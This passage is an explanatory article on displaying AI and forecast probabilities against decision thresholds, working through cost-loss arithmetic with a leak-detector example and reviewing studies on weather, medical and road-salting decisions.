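# Showing probabilities against decision thresholds: how people act on uncertain AI outputs

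## What does it mean to show a probability against a decision threshold?

Many automated systems give a person a probability and let them decide what to do. A weather service puts the chance of frost at 30%, and a road manager decides whether to send out the salt lorries. A hospital model estimates the risk that a growth is cancerous, and a doctor decides whether to operate. An AI monitor estimates the chance that another system's answer contains a fault, and a reviewer decides whether to read the answer before release. Every such choice has a decision threshold, which is the probability at which acting and not acting have the same expected loss, meaning the average loss over many similar cases. Above the threshold, acting leads to a smaller loss on average. Meteorologists and medical researchers have used this idea for decades, often to judge the value of a forecast or a test. It is a separate,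 practical question whether people would decide better if they saw the threshold beside the probability on the screen, because most of them have no training in statistics.

In an invented example, a leak detector on a home's water main shows an 8% chance that a pipe behind the kitchen wall is leaking. A plumber's visit costs 100 whether or not there is a leak, and prevents a loss of 1,000 if there is one. In this example, the plumber never fails and the owner cannot wait for a second reading. The owner is the operator, the person who sees the system's output and decides whether to act.

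If 100 owners all see 8% on the screen and call the plumber, they spend 10,000 between them. If none of them calls, about eight pipes leak and the damage comes to 8,000, so not calling is cheaper. At 12%, the visits still cost 10,000 but the damage comes to about 12,000, so calling is cheaper. The two totals are equal at 10%, which is the cost of a visit divided by the loss it prevents. The simple rule is therefore to act when the probability exceeds that ratio.

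Forecasters use the term "cost-loss problem" for this kind of choice between paying a fixed cost for protection and risking a larger loss. Palmer and Richardson's *Decisions, decisions…!* (2014), a note for users of European weather forecasts, uses the same ratio. If precautions cost a tenth of the loss, they are worth taking whenever the forecast probability exceeds 0.1. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI weather model, applies the same rule and cites work on it dating back to 1952. The rule also applies to checking AI output. In *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), the action is to send an AI system's answer for review. A 30% chance of a fault justifies the review if reviewing costs 0.20 of the loss it prevents, but not if it costs 0.40.

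A decision can turn out wrong in two ways. A false alarm is acting, or raising a flag, when the event does not occur, and a miss is failing to do so when it does. The eight flooded owners in the example suffered misses, although they made no mistake given what they knew.

An 8% reading can come from a detector that is right about nine homes in ten. Suppose that 1 home in 100 has a leak. This is the base rate, the share of all cases in which the event occurs. Suppose also that the detector reacts to 90% of homes with leaks and 10% of dry homes. Among 1,000 homes, it reacts to 9 of the 10 that leak and 99 of the 990 that do not, so 9 of its 108 reactions, about 8%, point to a real leak. This share of true cases among the flagged ones is the positive predictive value, which can be low when the event is rare, even if the detector is usually right.

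The rule also requires calibrated probabilities, meaning that they match observed frequencies. Of all the detector's 8% readings, about 8 in 100 should turn out to be leaks. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, give the example of a model that predicts a 90% chance of rain on days of which only 70% turn out wet. If 15 in 100 of the detector's 8% readings were leaks, an owner who compared 8% with the 10% threshold would wrongly conclude that the risk was below it.

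### Why 50% is usually the wrong line

Acting can be worthwhile even when the event is unlikely. At a reading of 30%, there is probably no leak, but waiting still costs the owner 300 on average, three times the price of the visit. Acting only above 50% would ignore these costs, because 50% only marks the point where a leak becomes more likely than not.

The leak case makes the ratio of harms easy to see. A false alarm wastes 100. A miss costs 1,000 where a visit would have cost 100, so it adds 900, nine times as much. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* gives the general correspondence: a threshold of 10% implies that a miss does nine times the harm of a false alarm, 25% implies three times, and 50% implies that the two are equally bad. So anyone who acts at 50% has taken a position on costs, probably without noticing. (The error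 can go the other way as well. If the visit cost 700, the owner should wait until the probability passed 70%.)

Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, discuss a higher-stakes case, a model that estimates before surgery the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They measure harm as the percentage of patients who die or suffer severe illness: 95 if doctors miss the cancer, 15 if they find and treat it, and 5 if they operate on a benign tumour. A miss therefore adds 80 and a false alarm adds 5, so the threshold is 5/(5 + 80), or 6%. The model misses 2% of cancers at that threshold, compared with 24% at a threshold of 50%. These harm figures are estimates, and a hospital with long waiting lists might consider a false alarm more harmful, but that harm would have to be 16 times as large for 50% to be the right threshold.

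### One reading, five displays

The designer of the leak detector can put the same 8% in front of the owner in several ways.

| Display | What the owner sees | What the owner must still work out |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | "No leak detected" | How likely a leak is, what line the maker used, and whether that line suits the owner's costs |
| Probability only | "Chance of a leak: 8%" | Where the threshold lies, and on which side of it 8% falls |
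| Recommendation only | "No visit needed" | Whether the costs behind the advice are the owner's own, and how close the case was |
| Probability with recommendation | "Chance of a leak: 8%. No visit needed" | Where the line lies, beyond the fact that it is above 8% |
| Threshold display | "Chance of a leak: 8%. A visit pays above 10%", or a bar with a line drawn at 10% | Whether 10% is the right line for this household, and whether anything the detector could not measure changes the 8% |

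A verdict names the more likely of two states, while a recommendation is an instruction that someone derived by comparing the probability with a threshold. When the probability of a leak is 8%, both suggest doing nothing. At 30%, the verdict is still "No leak detected", but the recommendation becomes "Call a plumber". An operator who mistakes the verdict for a recommendation will therefore not call a plumber when a visit is worth its price but does not seem urgent.

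Medical researchers have their own names for some of these formats. In *Evaluating the impact of prediction models*, Kappen, van Klei and colleagues (2018) call a display assistive if it gives only the probability, and directive if it gives a recommendation, with or without the probability. Assistive displays leave more room for the doctor's judgement, while directive ones take less effort to use. Neither term covers a threshold display, which states the threshold and leaves the operator to draw the conclusion. An experiment on a "directive" tool may therefore be evidence about either of two rows in the table, but it is evidence about the last row only if the participants also saw the threshold.

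The displays differ most when the operator has private information, meaning knowledge about the case that the system did not use. Suppose the owner notices a damp patch of a kind that is twice as common in homes with a leak as in homes without. The odds of a leak were 8 to 92 and are now 16 to 92, a probability of about 15%. If the display shows the probability and the 10% threshold, the owner can see that the case is now above the threshold. Few owners will do the arithmetic, but they can reach the same conclusion by noticing that 8% was already close to 10% and that the damp patch makes a leak more likely. An owner shown the probability and a recommendation knows that a leak has become more likely but can't tell whether it is now likely enough to act on. An owner shown only the recommendation can't tell that the case was close.

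Over-reliance is following the system when one should not, as when the owner trusts "No visit needed" despite the damp patch. Under-reliance is going against the system when one should follow it, as when an owner calls the plumber at 8% with no other reason to worry.

Costs also differ between operators. An owner whose cousin does plumbing for 60 has a threshold of 6%, and should call at 8%. Printing the 10% threshold at least lets such an owner see the assumption behind it and reject it. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, a guide to testing medical models, advises researchers to choose thresholds in discussion with clinicians and patients, and warns that one threshold is unlikely to suit every setting and person. Wynants and colleagues prefer to give patients a continuous risk when there is time to talk, and think that comparing it with a guideline's threshold may improve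 the conversation. In emergency medicine, where there is no time to deliberate, they favour risk groups with the recommendation attached, so even in theory the fullest display is not always the best.

### The line the manufacturer sets

Many devices have their own alarm cut-off, the score at which they raise an alert, and it need not equal the operator's decision threshold. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, describe the ordinary binary alert as a comparison between a measured value and a fixed cut-off that someone programmed beforehand. The best decision threshold for the operator depends on the base rate and on what each outcome is worth to the operator, and the programmer may have known neither.

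The maker of the leak detector might set its siren to sound at 40%, because customers return devices that go off in dry kitchens. At a reading of 25%, the siren then stays silent, even though waiting costs 250 on average and a visit costs 100. Another maker, more worried about lawsuits, might set it at 2%. That siren sounds at a reading of 8%, when the owner does best not to call the plumber. The siren reliably shows whether to call only if its cut-off is the owner's own threshold of 10%. It is then a binary signal of the decision threshold. A binary signal is any output that shows only whether a score is above or below a stated value.

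When the two lines differ, the operator has to weigh the alarm with other evidence. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, calculate how to do this when the person and the aid are equally good at telling real events from noise. In their example, half of the cases are real events and a false alarm is half as bad as a miss, which puts the decision threshold at one third. Their settings imply that an alert raises the probability of an event from 50% to about 65%, and that silence lowers it to about 27%. A person with no other evidence should therefore act after an alert but not after silence. A person with independent evidence should require less of it to act after an alert and more after silence. The threshold stays at one third in both cases because how bad each error is has not changed.

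### What counts as deciding well

Researchers have scored people's decisions in at least three ways: by agreement with the system, by accuracy, and by expected cost. The choice of measure can reverse a result. For example, the leak detector described earlier might give 100 readings of 8% and 100 of 30%, and show "No leak detected" every time because its maker set the decision threshold at 50%.

| What the owners do | Agreement with the verdict | Accuracy | Expected cost |
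|---|---|---|---|
| Never call | 100% | 81% | 38,000 |
| Call at 30%, not at 8% | 50% | 61% | 18,000 |
| Always call | 0% | 19% | 20,000 |

The owners in the middle row apply the threshold correctly. They look mediocre on agreement and accuracy, but they pay less than half as much as the "accurate" owners.

Agreement with the system's advice is a sound measure only if the advice already uses the right threshold and the operator knows nothing that the system does not. Nizri and colleagues used a version of this measure. They showed participants a chance of rain, asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity, and correlated the ratings with the predictions. The correlation shows whether people respond to the predicted chance of rain, but not whether they cancel at the right threshold, because the scenario didn't specify how bad it would be to get rained on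 or to cancel needlessly.

The usual definition of over-reliance has a related problem. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines it as accepting incorrect AI advice. If advice counts as incorrect whenever the event goes against it, all eight flooded owners over-relied, though any of them would be right to make the same choice tomorrow. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object that this kind of scoring leads to contradictions. A human-AI team that does worse than the AI alone appears to rely on it too little, but a count of the team's errors suggests too much reliance, because most of them come from accepting wrong advice. They instead compare people with a rational decision-maker who has the same information, and measure the gap in expected payoff. This also separates errors that matter from errors that don't, since an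 owner who calls at 9.9% makes the wrong choice but loses only 1 on average.

Like the 50% line, accuracy (the share of decisions that match the outcome) treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) prove that accuracy tracks expected loss only when the two errors are equally bad. They also had a language model survey 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024. At two of the three, accuracy was the most common measure, used in more than half of the papers. For the ovarian tumour model, a 31% line minimises wrong classifications. Among 100 patients, 41 of them with cancer, it classifies about 86 correctly, compared with 76 for the 6% line. But if each miss counts as 80 and each false alarm as 5, its errors total about 440, compared with about 180 for the 6% line.

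Expected cost is the only one of these measures that shows whether people act at the right point when errors cost different amounts. Roulston, Bolton and colleagues (2006) used it in *A Laboratory Study of the Benefits of Including Uncertainty Information in Weather Forecasts*, in which students ran an imaginary road company and decided each night whether to salt the roads. Salting cost 1,000 tokens, and the penalty for an untreated frozen road ranged from 2,000 on Saturday to 10,000 on Wednesday, so the correct threshold varied between 50% and 10%. A student who followed one fixed rule would be wrong on some nights. The researchers scored each choice by its expected profit rather than its actual profit, which they could do because they had set the costs and generated the temperatures themselves. A hospital or bank that scores its staff this way has to estimate the costs and the probabilities.

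## When is acting at the threshold the right decision?

In the leak example, acting has a fixed price and prevents the whole loss. Many decisions are less simple, such as whether to perform an operation that could fail or injure a patient who never needed it. The rule still works in such cases if the person deciding compares the harm of acting unnecessarily with the harm of failing to act when needed.

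Let F be the extra cost of a false alarm compared with correctly doing nothing, and M the extra cost of a miss compared with correctly acting. If the event has probability p, acting turns out wrong in a share 1 − p of similar cases, so its errors cost (1 − p) × F on average. Doing nothing turns out wrong in a share p of cases and costs p × M. The two are equal when

p = F / (F + M),

and this is the general decision threshold. For the leak, F is 100 and M is 900, which gives 10% as before. Doubling both costs would leave the threshold at 10%, because only their ratio matters.

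M has to leave out whatever the operator would have paid anyway, here the plumber's 100. An owner who enters the full 1,000 as M gets a threshold of about 9%, which is slightly too low. Keith and Mason define the cost of a miss the same way in *The Value in Probabilities for Aerodrome Forecasts*. They studied forecasts of poor visibility and low cloud, which airlines use to decide how much fuel a flight should carry. For a flight from Singapore to Melbourne, Qantas put the cost of a false alarm at $1,390 and the cost of a miss at $10,535, so the threshold was 11.7%.

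The cost-loss rule is a special case. If acting costs C and prevents the whole of a loss L, then F is C, M is L − C, and the threshold is C/L. If acting prevents only a fraction e of the loss, M shrinks to e × L − C, because the operator still suffers the rest, and the threshold rises to C/(e × L). Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, describes this as the cost of acting divided by the part of the loss that acting can prevent. A plumber who can prevent half of the damage is worth calling only when the probability is above 20%, and one who can prevent only a tenth is never worth calling. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) use the same form for medicine in *The threshold model revisited*, dividing the harm of a treatment by the product of the harm of the illness and the fraction of that harm the treatment prevents.

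### What a wrong choice costs

Subtracting the average cost of one choice from that of the other gives the price of choosing wrongly:

(F + M) × |p − threshold|.

The vertical bars mean that only the distance between p and the threshold matters, not which side p is on. If an owner ignores a 12% risk, the expected damage is 120, while a visit would have cost 100, so the error costs 20 on average.

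| Reading | Better choice | Average cost of the other choice |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Wait | 80 |
| 8% | Wait | 20 |
| 12% | Call | 20 |
| 30% | Call | 200 |
| 60% | Call | 500 |

Errors near the threshold therefore cost little, and a display that only helps owners tell 8% from 12% saves them little. A display matters most when the probability is far from the threshold but the decision is still easy to get wrong. Owners don't need a printed threshold to act on a reading of 95%, but they may well need one at 30%, because an owner who acts only above 50% will wait and lose 200 on average.

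In Keith and Mason's airport study, forecasters in Melbourne issued yes-or-no forecasts. Judging by their record, they forecast bad weather as soon as they thought it 2% likely. Keith and Mason attribute this caution to the forecasters' fear of failing to forecast bad weather. They calculated that forecast errors cost the Singapore flight an average of $231 with the 2% threshold, and would have cost $128 with a threshold of 11.7%.

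The same arithmetic limits what an experiment can detect, because even a very good display has little room to improve decisions when a crude rule already gives the right answer on most nights. In the road-salting games that Roulston and colleagues ran, one crude rule was to salt whenever the forecast was within 2°F of freezing. A student who followed it would have differed from one who applied the correct threshold on 6 of the 30 nights in the first game, 2 in the second and 3 in the third.

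### When a further test is better than either choice

The owner has so far had only two options, but a doctor can often order another test before deciding. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) worked out when this is worthwhile. Their model has two thresholds. Below the lower one, the "testing" threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the upper one, the "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. Between them, the doctor should test and act on the result. Without a test, their model has a single threshold, which Djulbegovic and colleagues write as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. B and H are the same quantities as M and F, so the formula gives the same threshold.

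A test is most useful at the threshold, where calling the plumber and waiting are equally good. Suppose the owner can hire a listening device for 20. It detects 90% of leaks (its sensitivity) and gives no alarm in 90% of dry homes (its specificity), and its errors are independent of those of the detector on the water main. At a reading of exactly 10%, calling the plumber and waiting each cost 90 more on average than a perfect decision would. Hiring the device and following its result costs only 38 more: 20 for the hire, 9 for missed leaks and 9 for needless visits.

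Kohn (2009), in *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds*, finds the two lines by comparing the expected costs of all three strategies. In the notation used here, they are:

- lower line = ((1 − specificity) × F + price of test) / (sensitivity × M + (1 − specificity) × F)
- upper line = (specificity × F − price of test) / ((1 − sensitivity) × M + specificity × F)

For the listening device, the lower line is 30/820, or about 4%, and the upper one is 70/180, or about 39%. An owner who sees 8% should therefore hire the device. A display with a single line at 10% would steer this owner towards doing nothing, which costs about 36 more on average. If a second check is available, the display needs two lines. (Waiting a day for another reading is also a kind of test, and its price is whatever damage the water does in the meantime.)

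Outside the middle zone, a test changes the decision too rarely to be worth doing. OSCTR's *Sensitivity, specificity and other statistics* (2020), a set of medical teaching notes, gives an example in which a negative test lowers the probability of disease from 33% to about 5%. A doctor who treats patients above 10% would then withhold treatment, but a doctor who treats everyone above 3% would treat the patient anyway, so the test would be pointless.

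If a test is free and harmless, the outer lines depend only on how far its results can move the probability. De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023) explain in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* that a positive result at the lower line raises the probability exactly to the treatment threshold, and a negative result at the upper line lowers it to the same point. A free listening device would be worth using when the probability is between about 1% and 50%. This zone narrows as the device's price rises and disappears above a price of 72, where the single line at 10% is right again.

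De Rooij and colleagues also describe a study in which doctors chose between testing, treating and doing neither for hypothetical patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis. The researchers inferred treatment thresholds from these choices and calculated the range of probabilities in which a rapid molecular test was the best option. The range was 8% to 97% for stable hospital patients and 0.08% to 23% for unstable ones. At a 30% probability of tuberculosis, the doctor should therefore test a stable patient but treat an unstable one immediately. These ranges are based on the doctors' choices, so any mistakes in how the doctors weighed the harms would affect them too.

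Mungan, in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, objects that the model assumes each test gives a yes-or-no result with fixed error rates. Many tests give a graded result, so a doctor can treat on a weak positive when the disease was already likely and require a strong one when it was less likely. A test is more useful when the doctor reads it this way, so the standard formulas recommend testing too rarely.

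### Whether the probability and the costs fit the case

Richardson shows that C/L is the best threshold when probabilities are calibrated, and recommends correcting uncalibrated ones before users see them. The harm from poor calibration depends on how far it shifts the point at which people act. The Melbourne forecasters overstated the chance of bad weather, so Keith and Mason estimated that acting on a stated 11.7% would have meant acting at a true probability of about 7%. The average cost for the Singapore flight would then have been $135, only $7 more than with perfectly calibrated forecasts. The difference is small because errors near the threshold add little cost, whereas a system that showed 2% when the true probability was 30% would do far more damage.

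Good calibration doesn't help if the threshold is based on someone else's costs. The threshold was 11.7% for the Singapore flight but 0.8% for a short flight from Sydney to Melbourne. If both flights arrived at the same time and used the same yes-or-no forecast, the threshold behind it would be badly wrong for at least one of them. Richardson lists cost-loss ratios from earlier studies of real users: 2% to 5% for orchard owners, 1% to 12% for aircraft fuel and 12.5% for gritting roads in winter.

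Even one operator may need a different line for each case. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank deciding whether to refuse a card payment that may be fraudulent. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank because it may prevent further fraud, while refusing a legitimate one costs the bank $20 by annoying the customer. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. For a payment of $100, F is 22 and M is 120, so the bank should refuse when the probability of fraud exceeds about 15%. For a payment of $1,000, the threshold is about 4%. A fixed line would therefore be wrong for most payments, but a display could recalculate it for each one.

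A decision's consequences are harder to value when they are not in dollars. De Rooij and colleagues compare two ways of finding the probability at which doctors should treat suspected tuberculosis. In one survey, the typical answer from 242 health professionals in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh was 25% when they were asked directly. Researchers calculated thresholds of between 2% and 6% from the likely harms and benefits. The gap was wider in a smaller survey in Rwanda, where the direct answer was 52.5% and the calculated values were between about 3% and 12%.

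The professionals may be bad at combining several harms into one number. In both surveys, even when researchers calculated the threshold from the professionals' own estimates of those harms, it was well below the one they gave directly. But the calculation may also leave out things they care about. De Rooij and colleagues suggest that doctors give more weight to a death they cause by treating than to one they allow by not treating. The surveys give mixed support to this idea. Adding cost and regret to the calculation raised the threshold from 2.8% to 11.9% in Rwanda, but lowered it from 2.9% to 2.0% in the larger survey. Until someone explains the gap, a display with a line at 3% would look wrong to many of these doctors, and they might be right.

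### Risk aversion

An owner who calls the plumber at 8% always pays 100, while one who waits pays nothing in 92 cases out of 100 and 1,000 in the other 8. Calling costs 20 more on average, but it removes the risk of losing 1,000. Roulston and colleagues measured this risk by the variance of the loss, which is zero for acting and L² × p × (1 − p) for not acting. An owner who would have to sell the car to find 1,000 might reasonably pay an extra 20 to avoid that risk. Such a person is risk-averse, and Richardson thinks most users of forecasts probably are.

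This is a good objection to a threshold calculated from money alone, but the general formula can account for it, because F and M can stand for how bad each outcome is for the operator. Suppose the owner considers losing 1,000 to be 15 times as bad as losing 100, instead of 10 times. If losing 100 counts as 1 unit of harm, F is 1 and M is 14, and the threshold falls to 1/15, or about 7%. This owner is right to call at 8%, even though the prices have not changed.

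Risk aversion lowers the threshold only if acting makes the outcome safer. Felder and Mayrhofer (2014), in *Risk Preferences*, show that it lowers both the testing and the treatment thresholds when the treatment is effective, because treating prevents the worst outcome. When the treatment is unreliable, risk aversion may be a reason to wait. For example, if a plumber stops either all of the damage or none of it, the worst result is a loss of 1,100, and only owners who call can suffer it.

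In the laboratory experiment in *Patient Preferences and Treatment Thresholds under Diagnostic Risk*, participants' average threshold for starting treatment was a 29.3% probability of illness, while a risk-neutral person's would have been 50.0%. Risk aversion accounted for three quarters of the difference and prudence for the rest. Prudence here means wanting treatment more because being ill would bring a further risk from a second illness. If real patients have these preferences, those who follow a risk-neutral threshold would often wait when they would rather be treated.

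Risk neutrality suits an operator who makes many small decisions whose gains and losses can even out. An insurer that covers 100,000 homes has little reason to pay extra for safety in any one of them. Risk neutrality also suits many laboratory games. In *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, Bolton and Katok (2018) had students play 100 rounds in which they could pay to avoid a possible loss of 100 tokens, worth ten cents. A student who pays when the risk is well below the threshold can hardly be guarding against hardship, so expected cost is a fair standard for judging that choice. The standard is less clearly fair in a hospital, which may see thousands of similar cases, because each patient faces the risk only once.

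Some people also dislike not knowing how reliable a probability is. *Decision Thresholds for Medical Tests Under Ambiguity Aversion* concludes that, when the probability of disease is itself uncertain, this dislike makes a test more attractive to someone who would otherwise go untreated and less attractive to someone who would otherwise be treated.

### Evidence that the system did not use

The last condition is that the operator knows nothing relevant beyond the displayed probability. The damp patch in the earlier example broke this condition. Such patches are twice as common in homes with a leak, so finding one doubled the odds of a leak and raised its probability from 8% to about 15%, above the threshold.

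The likelihood ratio of the evidence is the number that multiplies the odds. It would be 2 if, for example, 60% of leaking homes and 30% of dry ones had such a patch, regardless of what the detector showed. An owner who sees the patch and still waits loses 48 on average. The absence of a patch is also evidence, because it is 40/70 as common in leaking homes as in dry ones. An owner who sees 12% on the display and no damp should therefore lower the estimate to about 7% and wait.

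The distance from the threshold shows how strong evidence would have to be to change the decision. At 8%, a sign only 1.3 times as common in leaking homes as in dry ones is enough to raise the probability to the 10% threshold. At 2%, the sign would have to be more than 5 times as common. At 30%, a sign would have to be almost 4 times as common in dry homes as in leaking ones to lower the probability to 10%.

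This adjustment is wrong if the detector has already used the same evidence. Suppose its moisture sensor behind the wall detected the damp, which helped raise the reading to 8%. Then 8 in 100 homes with that reading and that patch have a leak, and the owner should wait. An owner who doubles the odds counts the patch twice and will usually call the plumber when there is no leak. The mistake costs only 20 on average here, but it grows with each additional sign counted twice. Three such signs, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would turn 8% into 41%. Elkan describes a similar error in software. Naive Bayesian classifiers treat every feature as independent evidence, even when several reflect the same fact, and their probabilities are usually too close to 0 or 1.

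Often the overlap is only partial. A detector that measures water pressure doesn't register damp, but a large leak both lowers the pressure and leaves a patch on the wall. Among homes with the same pressure reading, the patch might be only 1.2 times as common where there is a leak as where there isn't. The patch would then raise the probability from 8% to just over 9%, and the owner should still wait. So the owner needs to know how much the patch adds to the reading, rather than how often patches and leaks occur together in general. A note on the display such as "Based on water pressure only" would show that the detector did not count the patch directly, but not how much of the same information was already in the pressure reading.

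## Do people act at the right point when given the probability, a recommendation, or both?

Researchers have mostly studied this question with games in which they set every cost and give players no private information, so the researchers know the right point to act. In these games, people who see a probability usually decide better than people who see only a best guess, though they still choose wrongly in many rounds. Because players know the costs but have to work out the threshold themselves, the games provide direct evidence about showing probabilities and recommendations, but only indirect evidence about showing thresholds.

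Most of the games are about the weather. LeClerc points out in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* that much earlier work in cognitive psychology implied that non-experts would use forecast probabilities poorly.

### Adding uncertainty to a forecast

In Roulston and colleagues' road-salting game, all 51 students saw a forecast of the overnight low and knew the penalty for each night of the week. The first group, of 17, knew only that the forecasts were off by about 2°F on average. The second group, of 19, also saw an error range for each night that had a two-in-three chance of containing the true temperature. The third group, of 15, saw the range and the probability of freezing.

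| What the students saw | Expected profit per game (tokens) | Actual profit per game (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 14,180 | 14,530 |
| Forecast and error range | 15,590 | 14,530 |
| Forecast, error range and probability | 15,840 | 14,690 |

Showing the error range raised students' expected profit by about 1,400 tokens a game and reduced the variance of their profit, a measure of the risk they took, by about 30%. Adding the probability raised expected profit by only another 250 tokens, a quarter of the price of salting once, and this gain was not statistically significant. The three groups' actual profits barely differed because luck obscured the effect of better decisions.

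The gain may have been small because the range already gave students much of the same information. If the forecast is 34°F and the range is 2°F either way, the chance of freezing is about 16%. Few students would have calculated this, but they could see that a freeze was possible but fairly unlikely. The groups were also too small to rule out a useful gain. In the first game, students who saw both the probability and the range earned 710 tokens more than those who saw only the range, but by a rough calculation the true difference could be anywhere from a loss of 200 to a gain of 1,600. No students saw the probability without the range, so the experiment can't show the effect of the probability alone.

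The third group had everything in a threshold display except the threshold line, which moved from night to night with the penalty. At a 15% chance of freezing, students should have salted on Wednesday, when the threshold was 10%, but not on Saturday, when it was 50%. They had to work out the threshold by division every night or fall back on a rule of thumb.

### Advice without a probability

Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) added a recommendation to their own version of the salting game. According to Grounds (2016), in *Communicating Weather Uncertainty*, the recommendation alone led to decisions no better than those made with only a temperature forecast, but a recommendation with a probability improved decisions.

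Grounds then ran three more experiments with the same task. Players managed a road company for 60 nights. Salting cost $1,000 in play money, and leaving a road unsalted on a freezing night brought a $6,000 penalty, so the threshold for salting was a 17% chance of freezing. Everyone saw the forecast low temperature. Some players also saw the probability of freezing, some saw a recommendation on whether to salt, and in the second and third experiments some saw both. Grounds told players in the instructions that the recommendation came from an aid that weighed the uncertainty and the cost of salting against the penalty, but did not explain the 17% rule.

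After exclusions, the second experiment had 339 students and the third had 695 online workers. Both experiments paid a bonus for good results. Participants' average expected costs per night were as follows.

| What the players saw | Students | Online workers |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | $1,100 | $1,053 |
| Temperature and recommendation | $1,096 | $1,032 |
| Temperature and probability | $1,051 | $1,020 |
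| Temperature, probability and recommendation | $1,021 | $1,012 |

In both experiments, players did significantly better with the probability than with the temperature, but not with the recommendation alone. Players who saw both the probability and the recommendation had the lowest costs, but Grounds reports no significant difference between them and those who saw only the probability.

Salting every night costs $1,000 a night, so all of these groups did worse on average than a player who ignored the forecast and always salted. The best possible play would have cost roughly $930 a night. The combined display cut the students' avoidable cost, meaning the amount above $930, by nearly half and the online workers' by about a third, but both groups were still far from acting at the right point.

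The recommendation did surprisingly little, given that anyone who followed it every night would have played perfectly. This is probably because it often seemed wrong to players. The aid recommended salt on the 42 of 60 nights when the chance of freezing was at or above the 17% threshold. That chance averaged about 30% on those nights, so the road didn't freeze on about 30 of them. Good advice at a 17% threshold will often be followed by a night without freezing, but a player who never sees the probability has no way to know that.

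In the first experiment, 261 online workers received a flat dollar however well they played, and the displays made no significant difference to expected cost. Grounds suspects that people need a reason to make the effort of using a probability. The third experiment supports this, since it recruited from the same website but paid a bonus and found the effect, although no single experiment compared players with and without a bonus. This possible effect of payment matters for internet surveys such as *Understanding the use of forecast uncertainty information in decision making* (Morss and colleagues, 2009), in which about 1,500 people nationwide used rain or temperature forecasts to decide whether to protect against a possible flood or frost. Such a survey reaches a much wider public than a student laboratory does, but people making imaginary decisions may not use a probability as carefully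 as they would with money at stake.

### Low probabilities that still justify acting

Players in Grounds's experiments took the probability into account when they saw it. On nights below the threshold, they salted 16% to 19% of the time, compared with 20% to 25% for players who didn't see it. On nights above the threshold, when they should always have salted, they did so 67% of the time, compared with 61% or 62% for the others.

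Players made most of their mistakes when the chance of freezing was just above the threshold for salting. When it was between 17% and 23%, they failed to salt on 55% to 61% of nights, depending on the experiment. Their own threshold seems to have been somewhere between the correct one and 50%. If they had waited until a freeze was more likely than not, they would hardly have salted at all, because the probability never rose above 51%.

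In the first experiment, players who saw the probability wasted less salt on safe nights, but they more often made the mistake of not salting when the risk was just above 17%. A plausible explanation is that 20% looks small when players aren't told on the screen that 17% is enough to justify salting. In the later experiments, players who saw the recommendation made this mistake less often.

Grounds thinks the combination works because the probability makes people trust the advice. LeClerc and Joslyn (2011), in *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making*, had suggested that a forecast may seem more correct if what happens falls within the range it gave. The trust ratings in Grounds's third experiment fit this idea. Players who saw both the probability and the advice rated the forecasts 3.08 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 2.77 for players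 who saw only the advice. If Grounds is right, the recommendation shows people when to act and the probability gives them a reason to follow it. A printed threshold might also show people when to act, but the experiments didn't test one.

These errors cost little, since skipping the salt at a 20% risk costs $200 more on average than salting. The bonus may also have encouraged them. Each player received $72,000 of play money, and salting every night left $12,000. The bonus was one real dollar for every $2,000 above that, so a player who always salted earned no bonus. A player who skipped the salt only once, at a 20% risk, had a four-in-five chance of finishing $1,000 higher and a one-in-five chance of finishing $5,000 lower, but finishing lower lost them no real money. The bonus can't be the main cause, however, because the unpaid players in the first experiment made the error at least as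 often. Grounds points instead to a familiar finding from psychology, that people tend to prefer a gamble on a larger loss to a sure loss.

### Numeracy

Grounds tested whether probabilities help only people who are good with numbers, using seven questions about probability to measure numeracy. In all three experiments, players with higher scores had lower costs when they saw the probability, but they often had lower costs without it too. With numeracy as the only predictor, higher scores went with lower costs on every display in every experiment, except among the students who saw only the temperature.

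Numeracy must therefore help with something besides reading a percentage. Grounds suggests that numerate people are better at guessing the uncertainty behind a temperature forecast, or at seeing why a small chance of a large penalty justifies a regular expense. The second skill means finding the threshold. If less numerate people struggle with this, they need help finding the threshold as well as being given the probability.

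Grounds also looked separately at the least numerate quarter of players, who answered at most two questions correctly. The probability had no clear effect on them, good or bad. In the third experiment, their average cost was $1,035 with the probability and $1,070 with the temperature alone, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The second experiment had only 58 such players, so it could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

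The recommendation alone clearly helped one group, the online workers in the third experiment who had no education beyond high school. Their average cost was $1,115 with the temperature alone, $1,019 with the recommendation, $1,034 with the probability and $1,030 with both. The group had only 59 people across the four displays and was one of several that Grounds examined, so the result needs to be replicated. Education also did not consistently predict decision quality, since more education went with worse decisions in the first experiment and better ones in the third.

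### A third option

Salting is a choice between two options, and having more options might overload people who also have to think about probabilities. Han (2022), in *The Advantage of Numeric Uncertainty Information For Decision-Making With Two Thresholds*, tested this with 191 online workers who advised schools about snow. Participants lost 2 points for closing a school, and 8 points for keeping it open if six inches or more fell, so closing was worthwhile from a probability of 25%. Half of the participants could also delay opening by an hour and lose 1 point. Delaying was the best choice when six inches or more was less than 25% likely but at least one inch was more than 50% likely. All participants had to answer two questions about these losses correctly before they began.

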